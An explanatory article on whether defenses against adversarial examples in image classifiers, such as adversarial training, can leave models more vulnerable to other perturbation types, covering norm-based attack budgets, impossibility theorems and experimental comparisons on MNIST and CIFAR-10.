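# Whether defenses against adversarial examples can make models more vulnerable to other attacks

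## What it means for a defense to make a model easier to attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the best-known case, an attacker adds a faint pattern, calculated from the model's parameters, to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but the model labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025), research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently found in 2013 that ordinary optimisation methods produce such inputs. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for speech recognition, video, text and malware detection.

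A defense is a change in how people train or run a model that is meant to make adversarial attacks fail. Many defenses turned out not to work. Others work against the attacks their designers had in mind but do little against the rest. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) write in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, against other kinds of change to the input, defenses sometimes "even increase the model's vulnerability". This is hard to show because it requires comparing two models under an attack that the defense's designers may never have run.

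### Measuring a change

Most of this research concerns images, and most of it limits the attacker to small changes, on the assumption that these don't alter the correct label. Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. Suppose an image has three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the attacker adds 0.3 to the first, subtracts 0.1 from the second and leaves the third alone. The L1 size of the change is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.4. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, the square root of 0.3² + 0.1², or about 0.32. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel, 0.3.

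Limits on these measures permit different attacks. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 lets the attacker shift all three pixels by 0.1, but no pixel by more. An L1 limit of 0.3 permits that same change and also permits a shift of 0.3 on one pixel, which the L-infinity limit forbids. The two measures differ much more on real images. MNIST's images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L1 size of 78.4. Turning ten pixels from black to white gives an L1 size of only 10, but an L-infinity size of 1, the maximum. Roughly, a small L-infinity limit allows faint noise across the whole image, while a small L1 limit allows a few strong marks.

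No measure tracks meaning very well. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest pair of MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair by L2 distance was a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 leaves it a 4, yet that noise has an L2 size of 4.8. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another. Rotations and shifts fit none of the three measures, because sliding a picture sideways by three pixels changes a large share of its pixel values but not what it shows. Researchers treat them as a separate perturbation type, meaning a separate kind and size of change that an attacker may make.

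### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error the most. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Many attackers fall in between. Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another, so an attacker without access to the target's parameters can train a substitute model, make adversarial examples on it, and use them against the target.

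In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a principle they take from cryptography. An attack that uses this knowledge is called an adaptive attack. The outcome depends heavily on who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to an attack before the defender trains, the defender can train on that attack and, as Goodfellow notes, usually wins. A deployed model is in the opposite position because it stays fixed while attackers study it.

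### Adversarial training, and two ways past it

Adversarial training is the defense at the centre of most of the evidence. During training the developers generate adversarial examples against the current state of the model, attach the correct labels, and train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work adopted:

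$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The input $x$ and its correct label $y$ are drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all changes with an L-infinity size below some limit. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of those worst losses as low as possible. If the loss stays close to zero for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted change fools the model, but changes outside $\mathcal{S}$ still might.

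Finding the true inner maximum is generally infeasible for a neural network of useful size, so developers approximate it with an attack method. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and pulls the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$ after each one. Using projected gradient descent, Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model that kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Their model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46%.

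The set $\mathcal{S}$ fixes the perturbation type, and the attack method is the procedure that searches it. A defended model can fail against a new type or a new method. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, described a failure against new methods. Models trained on single-step adversarial examples usually resisted new single-step examples but usually fell to slower attacks that took many steps. They compared the situation to a game of whack-a-mole. In a survey of the field the following year, Goodfellow described a failure against a new type. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model had survived months of public attempts to break it within its L-infinity limit, but an attack measured in L1 broke it. He added that certified defenses, which prove that no change below a given size alters the model's answer, have the same weakness because the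 proof covers only one measure of size. This limitation remains, and according to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, certificates based on such measures are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts.

A defense's robustness claim is false if a better search finds adversarial examples inside $\mathcal{S}$, but it may still be true if the only examples found lie outside $\mathcal{S}$. Carlini and colleagues hold that finding examples outside $\mathcal{S}$ is useful research but does not count as breaking the defense, because its designers made no claim about such changes. This is fair to the designers, but less reassuring to whoever deploys the model, since attackers don't have to stay within an L-infinity limit.

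### No help, less help, and harm

Neither failure shows that the defense made the model more vulnerable. Showing that requires comparing the defended model's robust accuracy with that of the undefended model, which is the same model trained or run without the defense. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under the attack in question.

Sometimes the defended model does about as well under the new attack as the undefended one, so the defense neither helped nor did harm against that attack. An early case shows how easily this can be mistaken for added vulnerability. Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities of a first network, and it had cut the success rate of a leading attack of the time to 0.45%. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that a slightly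 modified version of that attack pushed 96.4% of images to a wrong label of the attacker's choosing, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The original attack had failed because of gradient masking, in which a model gives gradient-based attacks no useful direction without being any more robust. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner claimed only that distillation brought no extra security, even though the distilled network looks about ten points easier to attack in those two figures. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks and called the comparison not entirely fair. An attack tuned to one of two models will tend to make that model look weaker. They also told designers of future defenses that stopping existing attacks is not enough and that a defense "must also be effective against future attacks".

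In other cases, the defended model does better than the undefended one under the new attack but still falls well short of a model built to resist that attack. A low accuracy score alone doesn't show whether a defense gave this partial protection or made the model easier to attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) presents a defense that tries to clean the adversarial change out of an image before classification, and tests it along with older defenses on L1 and L2 attacks they were not built for. One of the older defenses, DiffPure, keeps 13.51% accuracy under L1 attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. That is a gain if the same attacks would drive an undefended classifier to nearly zero, as strong attacks can. Partial protection is also the normal result of trying to cover many attacks with one model. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*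 (2026) surveys training on several perturbation types, new training objectives, larger models and combinations of models, and judges the gains limited in all of them.

A defense is harmful if the defended model scores lower than the undefended one under the same attack, run with the same effort on both. Tramèr and Boneh meant this by increased vulnerability, and they also proved that in a simple statistical model, gaining some robustness of one type requires becoming weaker to another. Goodfellow and Papernot's "whack-a-mole" describes a milder problem, in which a defense leaves some existing vulnerabilities unfixed but doesn't make them worse.

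### Why clean accuracy cannot settle it

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, does not show whether a defense has made the model easier to attack, though it is the number developers look at first. Carlini and Wagner's networks scored 99.4% without distillation and 99.1% with it. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (Tanay, Andrews and Griffin, 2018) describes a more telling experiment, an attempt to make a model as fragile as possible without changing its test results.

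Their idea is clearest for a linear classifier, which multiplies the image $x$ by a list of weights $w$ and decides between two classes by the sign of the result. Suppose there is a direction $u$ in which natural images do not vary, so that $u \cdot x = 0$ for every one of them. On MNIST, the outer pixels that are always black give such directions. If we replace $w$ with $w' = w + ku$, natural images are classified as before, because $w' \cdot x = w \cdot x$. But a change to the image of length $2|w \cdot x| / \lVert w' \rVert$ is enough to flip the sign, and this length shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, because $\lVert w' \rVert$ grows. When Tanay and colleagues raised $k$ from 0 to 100 on the task of telling 3s from 7s, the error rate stayed at 2.0%.

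They then modified the first layer of a neural network for reading house numbers in much the same way. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but over 1,000 test images, the median L2 size of the change needed to fool the network fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of about 22. This modification is not a defense, and the result does not suggest that real defenses act this way. But it shows that unchanged clean accuracy does not imply unchanged security, because the two networks differ in directions that natural images do not test.

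### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. They describe one model with and without a defense that its developers built against attack A.

| | Clean accuracy | Under attack A | Under attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 95% | 0% | 20% |
| Defended model | 94% | 60% | 10% |

The defense has made the model more vulnerable to B, halving its accuracy from 20% to 10%. If the defended model had scored 20%, the defense would have been no help against B. If it had scored 35%, the defense would have helped, though less than a specialised defense that reached, say, 55%. The clean accuracy could be 94% in any of these cases.

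The defense may still be worth keeping, even though it makes the model weaker against B. Suppose an attacker can run both attacks and picks the more damaging one for each image. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that survive whichever attack the attacker picks. For the undefended model it is 0%, because attack A always works. For the defended model, 60 out of 100 images survive A and 10 survive B. If those 10 are all among the 60, worst-case accuracy is 10%. If there is no overlap, it is 0%, the same as without the defense. The defense therefore reduces the damage this attacker can do as long as some images survive both attacks.

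Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way, image by image over all the attacks, and criticize reports that one defense is better on attack X and another on attack Y. They are right when the goal is to choose between models that will face a well-equipped attacker within a fixed set of limits. However, the same count can hide a loss. Anyone who looked only at worst-case accuracy in the table would see it rise from 0% to as much as 10%, and would not learn that attack B had become more effective.

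How much that loss matters depends on who attacks and how. If attackers use either A or B but can't choose the more effective one, the defended model does better overall until B makes up about 86% of attacks. Goodfellow made a related calculation for a real defense on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That defense reduced clean accuracy, so it improved overall accuracy only if at least about 7.1% of the inputs were adversarial. He warned that the true tradeoff was uncertain, because a smarter attack or a different perturbation type could lower the robust accuracy of either model.

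Some real attackers seem to have only simple tools. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which Apruzzese and colleagues went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without optimising anything. For the operators of such a detector, a defense that gained 60 points against calculated noise but lost 10 against blurring would do more harm than good.

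## Proofs that resisting one attack can mean yielding to another

For some kinds of data, no classifier can resist both of two particular attacks, however much data and computing power its developers have, so a defense that works against one leaves the model open to the other. The proofs build on linear classifiers, for which the damage from any attack can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Concentrated and spread-out weights

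A linear classifier computes a score, $w \cdot x + b$, and chooses the class by the score's sign. The absolute value of the score is the margin. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so an attacker flips the class by lowering a positive score, or raising a negative one, by at least the margin.

An L-infinity attacker with budget $\epsilon$ may move every feature by up to $\epsilon$. The best plan is to move all of them by the full amount, each in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. An L1 attacker has a total of $\epsilon$ to spend, and each unit spent on a feature shifts the score by that feature's weight. The best plan is to spend everything on the feature with the largest weight. Leaving aside limits on the feature values themselves, the smallest changes that flip the answer therefore have these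 sizes:

$$\epsilon_\infty = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}, \qquad \epsilon_1 = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\max_i |w_i|}$$

Two linear classifiers each use 100 features and have a margin of 1 on the same input. The first puts a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, so flipping its prediction takes a change of 1 in either L-infinity or L1 distance. The second puts a weight of 0.1 on every feature. Its weights sum to 10, so an L-infinity change of 0.1 is enough to flip its prediction, but an L1 attack needs a change of 10. Spreading the weight makes the classifier ten times easier to fool with small changes to every feature and ten times harder to fool with large changes to a few. The L2 distance needed is 1 for both.

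Mathematicians call L1 and L-infinity dual norms because when an attack is limited in one, the other is the right measure of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same rule for any differentiable loss, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the rule holds approximately for small changes to a neural network's input. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses the L-infinity case of the rule to certify linear output layers.

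Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, applied the rule to training. They built on a proof that, for support vector machines (a standard way of fitting a linear classifier), training against worst-case noise in one norm amounts to penalising the weights in the dual norm. Defending against L1 attacks means penalising the largest weight, which evens the weights out. Defending against L-infinity noise means penalising the sum of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. They tested several penalties on a spam filter that looked for 200 words and a malware detector that counted 114 keywords in PDF files. When attackers changed only a few features, the classifier with evened-out weights held up best. They ran no L-infinity attacks on these detectors, since a spammer wants to change few words, so the tests support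 only the L1 half of the argument.

The two formulas don't make a conflict unavoidable, because both distances grow with the margin, and on easy enough data a classifier could have a large enough margin to resist both attacks. An impossibility proof requires data on which no classifier can resist both.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented suitable data to study a different conflict, between clean accuracy and robustness to L-infinity noise. Tramèr and Boneh took it over to study two attacks at once. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are as follows:

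$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1)$$

The strong feature $x_0$ usually equals the label. Each of the $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ in the direction of the label, where $\eta$ is a constant divided by $\sqrt{d}$. One weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but many together are informative.

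Suppose $d$ is 10,000, $\eta$ is 0.02, and $x_0$ is correct 97.7% of the time. One classifier returns the sign of $x_0$. Another returns the sign of the sum of the weak features. This sum has a mean of 200 in the correct direction and a standard deviation of 100, so the second classifier is wrong only when the sum falls more than two standard deviations below its mean. Both classifiers are therefore right 97.7% of the time.

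| | Clean accuracy | L-infinity noise of 0.04 | L1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Noise of 0.04 can't turn +1 into a negative number, so it doesn't affect the first classifier. But applied to all 10,000 weak features, it moves the second classifier's total by 400, from an average of 200 on the correct side to 200 on the wrong side. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn $x_0$ from +1 to −1 and defeat the first classifier every time, but the same budget moves the second classifier's total by only 2.

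### Why a better classifier doesn't help

Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier faces this conflict, including non-linear ones and ones trained on unlimited data. Write $\mathcal{R}(f; S)$ for the adversarial error of a classifier $f$, the share of inputs on which some change in the set $S$ makes it wrong. Let $S_\infty$ contain all changes with an L-infinity size of at most $2\eta$, and $S_1$ all changes with an L1 size of at most 2. Their Theorem 1 states:

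$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathcal{R}(f; S_\infty) + \mathcal{R}(f; S_1)\big] \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every classifier } f$$

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive when no model can achieve an accuracy above 1/2, averaged over attacks of both types. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 already achieves 1/2.

The proof needs only one attack of each type. The noise attack shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ away from the correct label, and the L1 attack reverses the sign of $x_0$. Suppose the noise attack hits an input with label +1. Its strong feature still behaves like that of a +1, but its weak features now have exactly the distribution of a −1. Now suppose the L1 attack hits an input with label −1. Its weak features still behave like those of a −1, and its strong feature now behaves like that of a +1. The two attacked inputs have the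 same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. Writing $r_\infty$ and $r_1$ for the two attacks, this gives

$$\Pr[f(x + r_\infty) = y] + \Pr[f(x + r_1) = y] = 1$$

Other changes within the budgets can only lower these accuracies further, and the theorem follows.

In the example, a classifier that weighs all the features in the statistically best way has a clean accuracy of about 99.5%, higher than either of the other two classifiers. Its accuracy falls to about 14% under this noise attack and to 86% when the attacker reverses $x_0$. Giving $x_0$ more weight would raise accuracy under the noise attack and lower accuracy under the reversal by the same amount.

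Theorem 1 limits the two robust accuracies to a total of 100%, but it doesn't imply that every defense does harm. If an undefended model scores close to zero against both attacks, a defense can improve one score without lowering the other. However, the classifier that sums the weak features already scores 2.3% and 97.6%, a total of 99.9%. Any defense that improves its accuracy against noise by more than about 0.1 points must lower its accuracy against L1 attacks.

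On this data, adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to L1 attacks. Tsipras and colleagues proved that an ordinary support vector machine gets over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% against noise of size $2\eta$, while one trained on adversarial noise relies on the strong feature alone and scores $p_0$ on both. (They assumed slightly different numbers, with $\eta$ at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p_0$ at most 97.5%.) They did not consider L1 attacks, but an L1 change of 2 would defeat the adversarially trained model every time. The same change would hardly affect the ordinary model, which must depend on the weak features because noise can fool it so thoroughly.

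The conflict depends on having many features. With the same signal as in the example, reversing the weak features takes L-infinity noise of 0.04 when there are 10,000 of them, but 0.4 when there are only 100. The conflict also depends on the pair of norms. Measured in L2, reversing all the weak features takes noise of 4 and reversing the strong one takes 2, whatever the number of features, so neither takes much less noise than the other. Tramèr and Boneh extend their argument to other pairs of dual norms, but not to L2, which is its own dual.

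### Rotations and shifts

Tramèr and Boneh's second theorem replaces the L1 attack with small rotations and translations of features placed on a grid, like pixels. The weak features are interchangeable, so the only effect of a rotation or translation is to move the strong feature, $x_0$, to one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The strong feature now follows a normal distribution around $y$, so a classifier can't recognise it by its exact value of +1 or −1.

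A classifier can ignore all $N$ positions and add up the remaining weak features. No shift can affect it, but noise defeats it. If it relies on $x_0$ instead, it resists noise, but the attacker can hide $x_0$ among the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the average adversarial error of any classifier against noise of $2\eta$ and these movements is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - O\!\left(1/\sqrt{N}\right)$$

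The second term is the most a classifier can gain over guessing. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of positions halves it.

The proof again makes attacked inputs with opposite labels look alike, but a shift can do this only approximately. The attacker first swaps $x_0$ with a feature at a random position. The result is hard to distinguish from data in which every feature is weak, because one unusual value among $N$ normally distributed ones doesn't stand out much. A second swap, chosen with suitable probabilities, brings the result close to data in which $x_0$ points to the wrong label. The remaining mismatch is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, which causes the gap in the bound.

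With 49 positions, at least 200 weak features and $\eta = 2/\sqrt{d}$, one classifier has an error below 10% against noise and another has an error below 10% against shifts. But a simulation with 100,000 samples gives a lower bound of about 42.5% on any single classifier's average error across the two attacks. A model with 90% accuracy against noise could therefore have at most about 25% accuracy against shifts. The grid only crudely represents an image, though, because shifting a photograph moves whole objects and keeps neighbouring pixels together, and a classifier can use that structure to find the objects again.

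### How much of this carries over to real data

Tramèr and Boneh write that such distributions are much simpler than real data, and that results about them need not imply that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble the weak features.

There is some support for that hypothesis. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while an adversarially trained one did not. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by letting it use only the pixels most closely related to the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports that the division into robust and non-robust features predicted how the leading networks of the time behaved on real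 datasets. Both papers make the picture of strong and weak features more plausible, but they consider only one attacker at a time, so they don't show that a classifier for real images must give up resistance to one attack to resist another.

Human vision is a good reason to doubt that these proofs apply to real photographs. In the invented data, the attacks replace so much of the evidence that nobody could recover the label reliably. If people can still recognise a photograph after faint noise and also after a few strong marks, then at least one classifier, human vision, resists both, and no theorem like the first can hold for those photographs. Tsipras and colleagues partly answer the same objection in their own setting by arguing that trained models may still rely on fragile features even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. The conflict would then come from how models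 learn, and better training might remove it.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) removes the conflict between robustness and correctness by redefining the size of a change. It measures size relative to where the other classes lie, so that any change that turns one class into another is larger than 1. The correct labelling is then robust to every change of size up to 1. But computing this measure exactly requires knowing where the classes lie, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn.

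### Slightly smaller budgets

Even on the invented data, the impossibility depends on the budgets. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh cut the noise by a quarter, to $1.5\eta$, and raise the L1 budget from 2 to 3. With $\eta = 2/\sqrt{d}$ and the strong feature again correct 97.7% of the time, the following classifier has a worst-case accuracy of at least 65% against the two perturbation types:

$$f(x) = \text{sign}\Big(3 \cdot \text{sign}(x_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{d}}\, x_i\Big)$$

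When $x_0$ is correct, the first term contributes 3 towards the right answer and the sum contributes 4 on average. The noise attack takes 6 away from the sum, leaving 3 + 4 − 6 = 1. The L1 attack turns the 3 into −3, leaving −3 + 4 = 1, and uses the rest of its budget on weak features with almost no effect. Both attacks leave a small average margin on the correct side. The classifier uses only the sign of $x_0$, so pushing $x_0$ further does no more damage. Tramèr and Boneh show that no linear classifier could do this. With the same budgets, the classifier that sums the weak features has only about 16% accuracy against noise, and the one that uses $x_0$ alone still falls to 0% against L1.

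Noise of $2\eta$ makes the weak features a perfect forgery of the other class, but with $1.5\eta$ the forgery is imperfect and a non-linear model can take advantage of that. (An attacker who blends the two perturbation types still defeats every classifier here.)

### Networks with proofs against every norm

The strongest opposing result comes from real images. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) presents the first networks trained to have useful certified robustness to L1, L2 and L-infinity changes at the same time. The networks are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions and the network is a linear classifier within each. Inside a region, the dual-norm formulas give the exact distance to the decision boundary. The training method pushes the decision boundaries and the edges of the regions away from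 the training images, in L1 and L-infinity distance.

A guarantee for those two norms also implies one for every norm between them. If a linear classifier gives the same answer for all L1 changes up to $\epsilon_1$ and all L-infinity changes up to $\epsilon_\infty$, it also gives that answer for every mixture of the two, including all L2 changes up to roughly $\sqrt{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}$. For MNIST, Croce and Hein used limits of 1 for L1 and 0.1 for L-infinity, which give an L2 limit of about 0.32.

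With these limits and an L2 limit of 0.3, at least 79.2% of the MNIST test images they checked were provably safe from all three perturbation types, while attacks left an undefended network with at most 11.5% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they used a larger L1 limit of 2 but smaller L2 and L-infinity limits of 0.1 and 2/255. There, 35.4% of the images checked were provably safe, and attacks again left the undefended network with at most about 11% accuracy. The defense raised the error on unaltered images from 23% to 47% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.9% to 3.0% on MNIST.

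These results refute the general claim that robustness to L1 changes and robustness to L-infinity changes exclude each other. They don't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns different data. In the invented data, reversing one feature was enough to destroy the strongest evidence. On MNIST, an L1 budget of 1 lets the attacker turn a single pixel from black to white, but no single pixel is enough to identify the digit. The limits are also small, and Croce and Hein proved that a conflict is avoidable only at these sizes, not at the larger ones that attackers may use.

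*Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) finds that L-infinity adversarial training makes L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks point in more similar directions, and attributes this to a flatter decision boundary. This is another reason for doubt, because resisting one attack should help somewhat against others that point in a similar direction. But the direction of an attack doesn't show how large it must be to succeed, so this evidence can't replace a comparison of accuracies.

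### Theory from 2026

Recent work clarifies when robustness involves a tradeoff, but does not settle the question for two attackers. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies classifiers that can take any shape, and bounds how far the decision regions of a robust classifier can be from those of the most accurate one. For an attacker with budget $\epsilon$, the distance is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or of order $\epsilon$ when the best boundary is smooth enough. The result holds for any norm, and it suggests that some earlier incompatibility proofs depended on allowing only simple classifiers. For small budgets, one might also infer that an L1-robust and an L-infinity-robust classifier are close to each other, since both are close to the same best classifier. However, a budget that is small for each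 pixel can be large overall. For example, noise of 0.04 on each of 10,000 features has an L2 size of 4.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) concludes that, in the models it analyses, the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from features that are useful but not robust. The conflict would disappear if developers could replace those with robust features, but this remedy can fail when there are two attackers. In the invented data, the weak features are not robust to noise and the strong one is not robust to L1 changes, so no features remain after discarding those that either attacker can manipulate.

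In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) prove that making a model ignore colour changes can raise its lowest possible sensitivity to small noise. For very small noise, the damage is proportional to the size of the loss gradient, measured in the dual norm. The proof assumes that the gradient has at least a certain strength along some direction $u$ that matters for the task. To ignore colour changes completely, the model must also have no gradient along any colour direction. If $u$ lies partly along the colour directions, the gradient must reach the required strength through the remaining directions alone, so its smallest possible size grows. In the L2 norm, if $u$ lies at 45 degrees to the colour directions, this minimum is at least 41% larger, and so is the model's lowest possible sensitivity to noise.

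This result is narrower than Theorem 1. It raises a minimum, but an undefended model may already be so far above that minimum that defending it against colour changes doesn't make it more sensitive to noise. The converse is weaker still, because the proof shows that a model with the smallest possible gradient keeps some sensitivity to colour, but not that it has more than before. The result also doesn't cover L1 or L-infinity noise, although Xie and colleagues illustrate it with L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-100, one existing method for training against several attacks kept 25.5% accuracy against L-infinity noise but only 2.9% against a colour attack, while another kept 4.7% and 30.3%. These figures are consistent with a tradeoff, but they only compare defended models with one another, so they don't show that either defense made a model more vulnerable.

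*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports lower robust accuracy when attackers can use L1, L2 and L-infinity changes than when they are limited to one norm, but accuracy improved with more training examples or a stronger signal. More examples would not reduce the conflict between attacks for the data in Theorem 1, because the theorem already covers classifiers that know the distribution exactly. A stronger signal would reduce it, because noise of a fixed size could no longer reverse the weak features.

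Deployed defenses may or may not be near the limits these theorems describe. *Auto-ART* (2026) finds that models trained against L-infinity noise were consistently weakest against L1 attacks, as the dual-norm argument predicts. But it does not compare them with undefended models, so the training could have either partly protected them against L1 attacks or made them more vulnerable.

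## Defended and undefended models under unfamiliar attacks

The proofs concern invented data. To test real image classifiers, researchers train a model against one type of perturbation, then attack both it and an undefended model with another type. Several groups ran such experiments between 2017 and 2021, using convolutional networks that were standard then but are small now, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer vision models. The defense gave partial protection against the unfamiliar attack in many of these comparisons, but in a few it made the model clearly more vulnerable, mainly to shifted images and simulated fog.

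### Partial protection and no protection

Tramèr and Boneh followed their proofs with experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained separate models against L-infinity noise, L1 changes, and rotations combined with shifts. On MNIST, they limited L-infinity noise to 0.3 and L1 changes to 10. On CIFAR-10, the limits were 4/255 and 2000/255 (about 7.8). Rotations went up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. They attacked each model on 1,000 test images with up to three attack methods per perturbation type, and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them.

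| Robust accuracy | Undefended | Trained on L-infinity | Trained on L1 | Trained on rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.0% | 71.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 0.0% | 16.4% | 66.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, rotations and shifts | 5.9% | about 9% | – | about 83% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, L1 | 12.4% | 12.1% | 78.5% | – |
| MNIST, L2 | 8.5% | 11.3% | 50.6% | – |
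| MNIST, rotations and shifts | 0.0% | under 1% | – | 94.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the model trained on L-infinity noise beat the undefended model under both unfamiliar attacks, but fell far short of the models built for those attacks. Its gain of about three points against rotations and shifts is barely more than chance could produce with 1,000 images. L1 training transferred much better, giving 53.4% accuracy against L-infinity noise, although the two perturbation types are opposites in the theory for linear classifiers.

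On MNIST, neither L1 training nor L-infinity training protected against the other type of perturbation. The difference between 12.4% and 12.1% is three images. The defended MNIST model has gradient masking, so a comparison using only one attack method could have made either the defended or the undefended model look much more robust.

None of these figures shows a defense making a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Tramèr and Boneh do report a tradeoff on both datasets, but it comes from comparing defended models with each other. Models trained on several perturbation types at once did worse on each type than models trained on that type alone.

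### Why scores near zero hide harm

The table could hardly have shown harm, because four of the seven undefended scores are already 0% and the others are below 13%. Suppose an undefended model misclassifies an image once it is shifted by two pixels, and a defended model does so once it is shifted by one. The defended model is easier to attack, but both models get the image wrong if the attacker may shift it by three pixels.

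A weaker attack would reveal the difference, as would measuring the smallest change that fools each model, which Tanay and colleagues did with their deliberately weakened network. Sometimes a different undefended network is enough. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used the same MNIST limits as Tramèr and Boneh, 30 degrees and 3 pixels. Its undefended network kept 26% accuracy where Tramèr and Boneh's kept none, so a defended network could still score lower.

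Their attack tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles on each image, 775 in all. They counted an image as correct only if the model classified every version correctly. The search doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't distort the comparison, and it tries the same number of versions on both models.

| Accuracy | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, trained on L-infinity | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity |
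|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| Worst shift | 89.8% | 34.1% | 66.2% | 59.0% |
| Worst rotation | 71.0% | 72.0% | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| Worst combination | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

The MNIST result is the clearest case in these experiments of a defense making a model more vulnerable to a deliberate attack. The defense lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it lowered accuracy under the worst shift from 89.8% to 34.1%. Shifts caused the damage, since the defended model was no less accurate than the undefended one when the attacker could only rotate the image.

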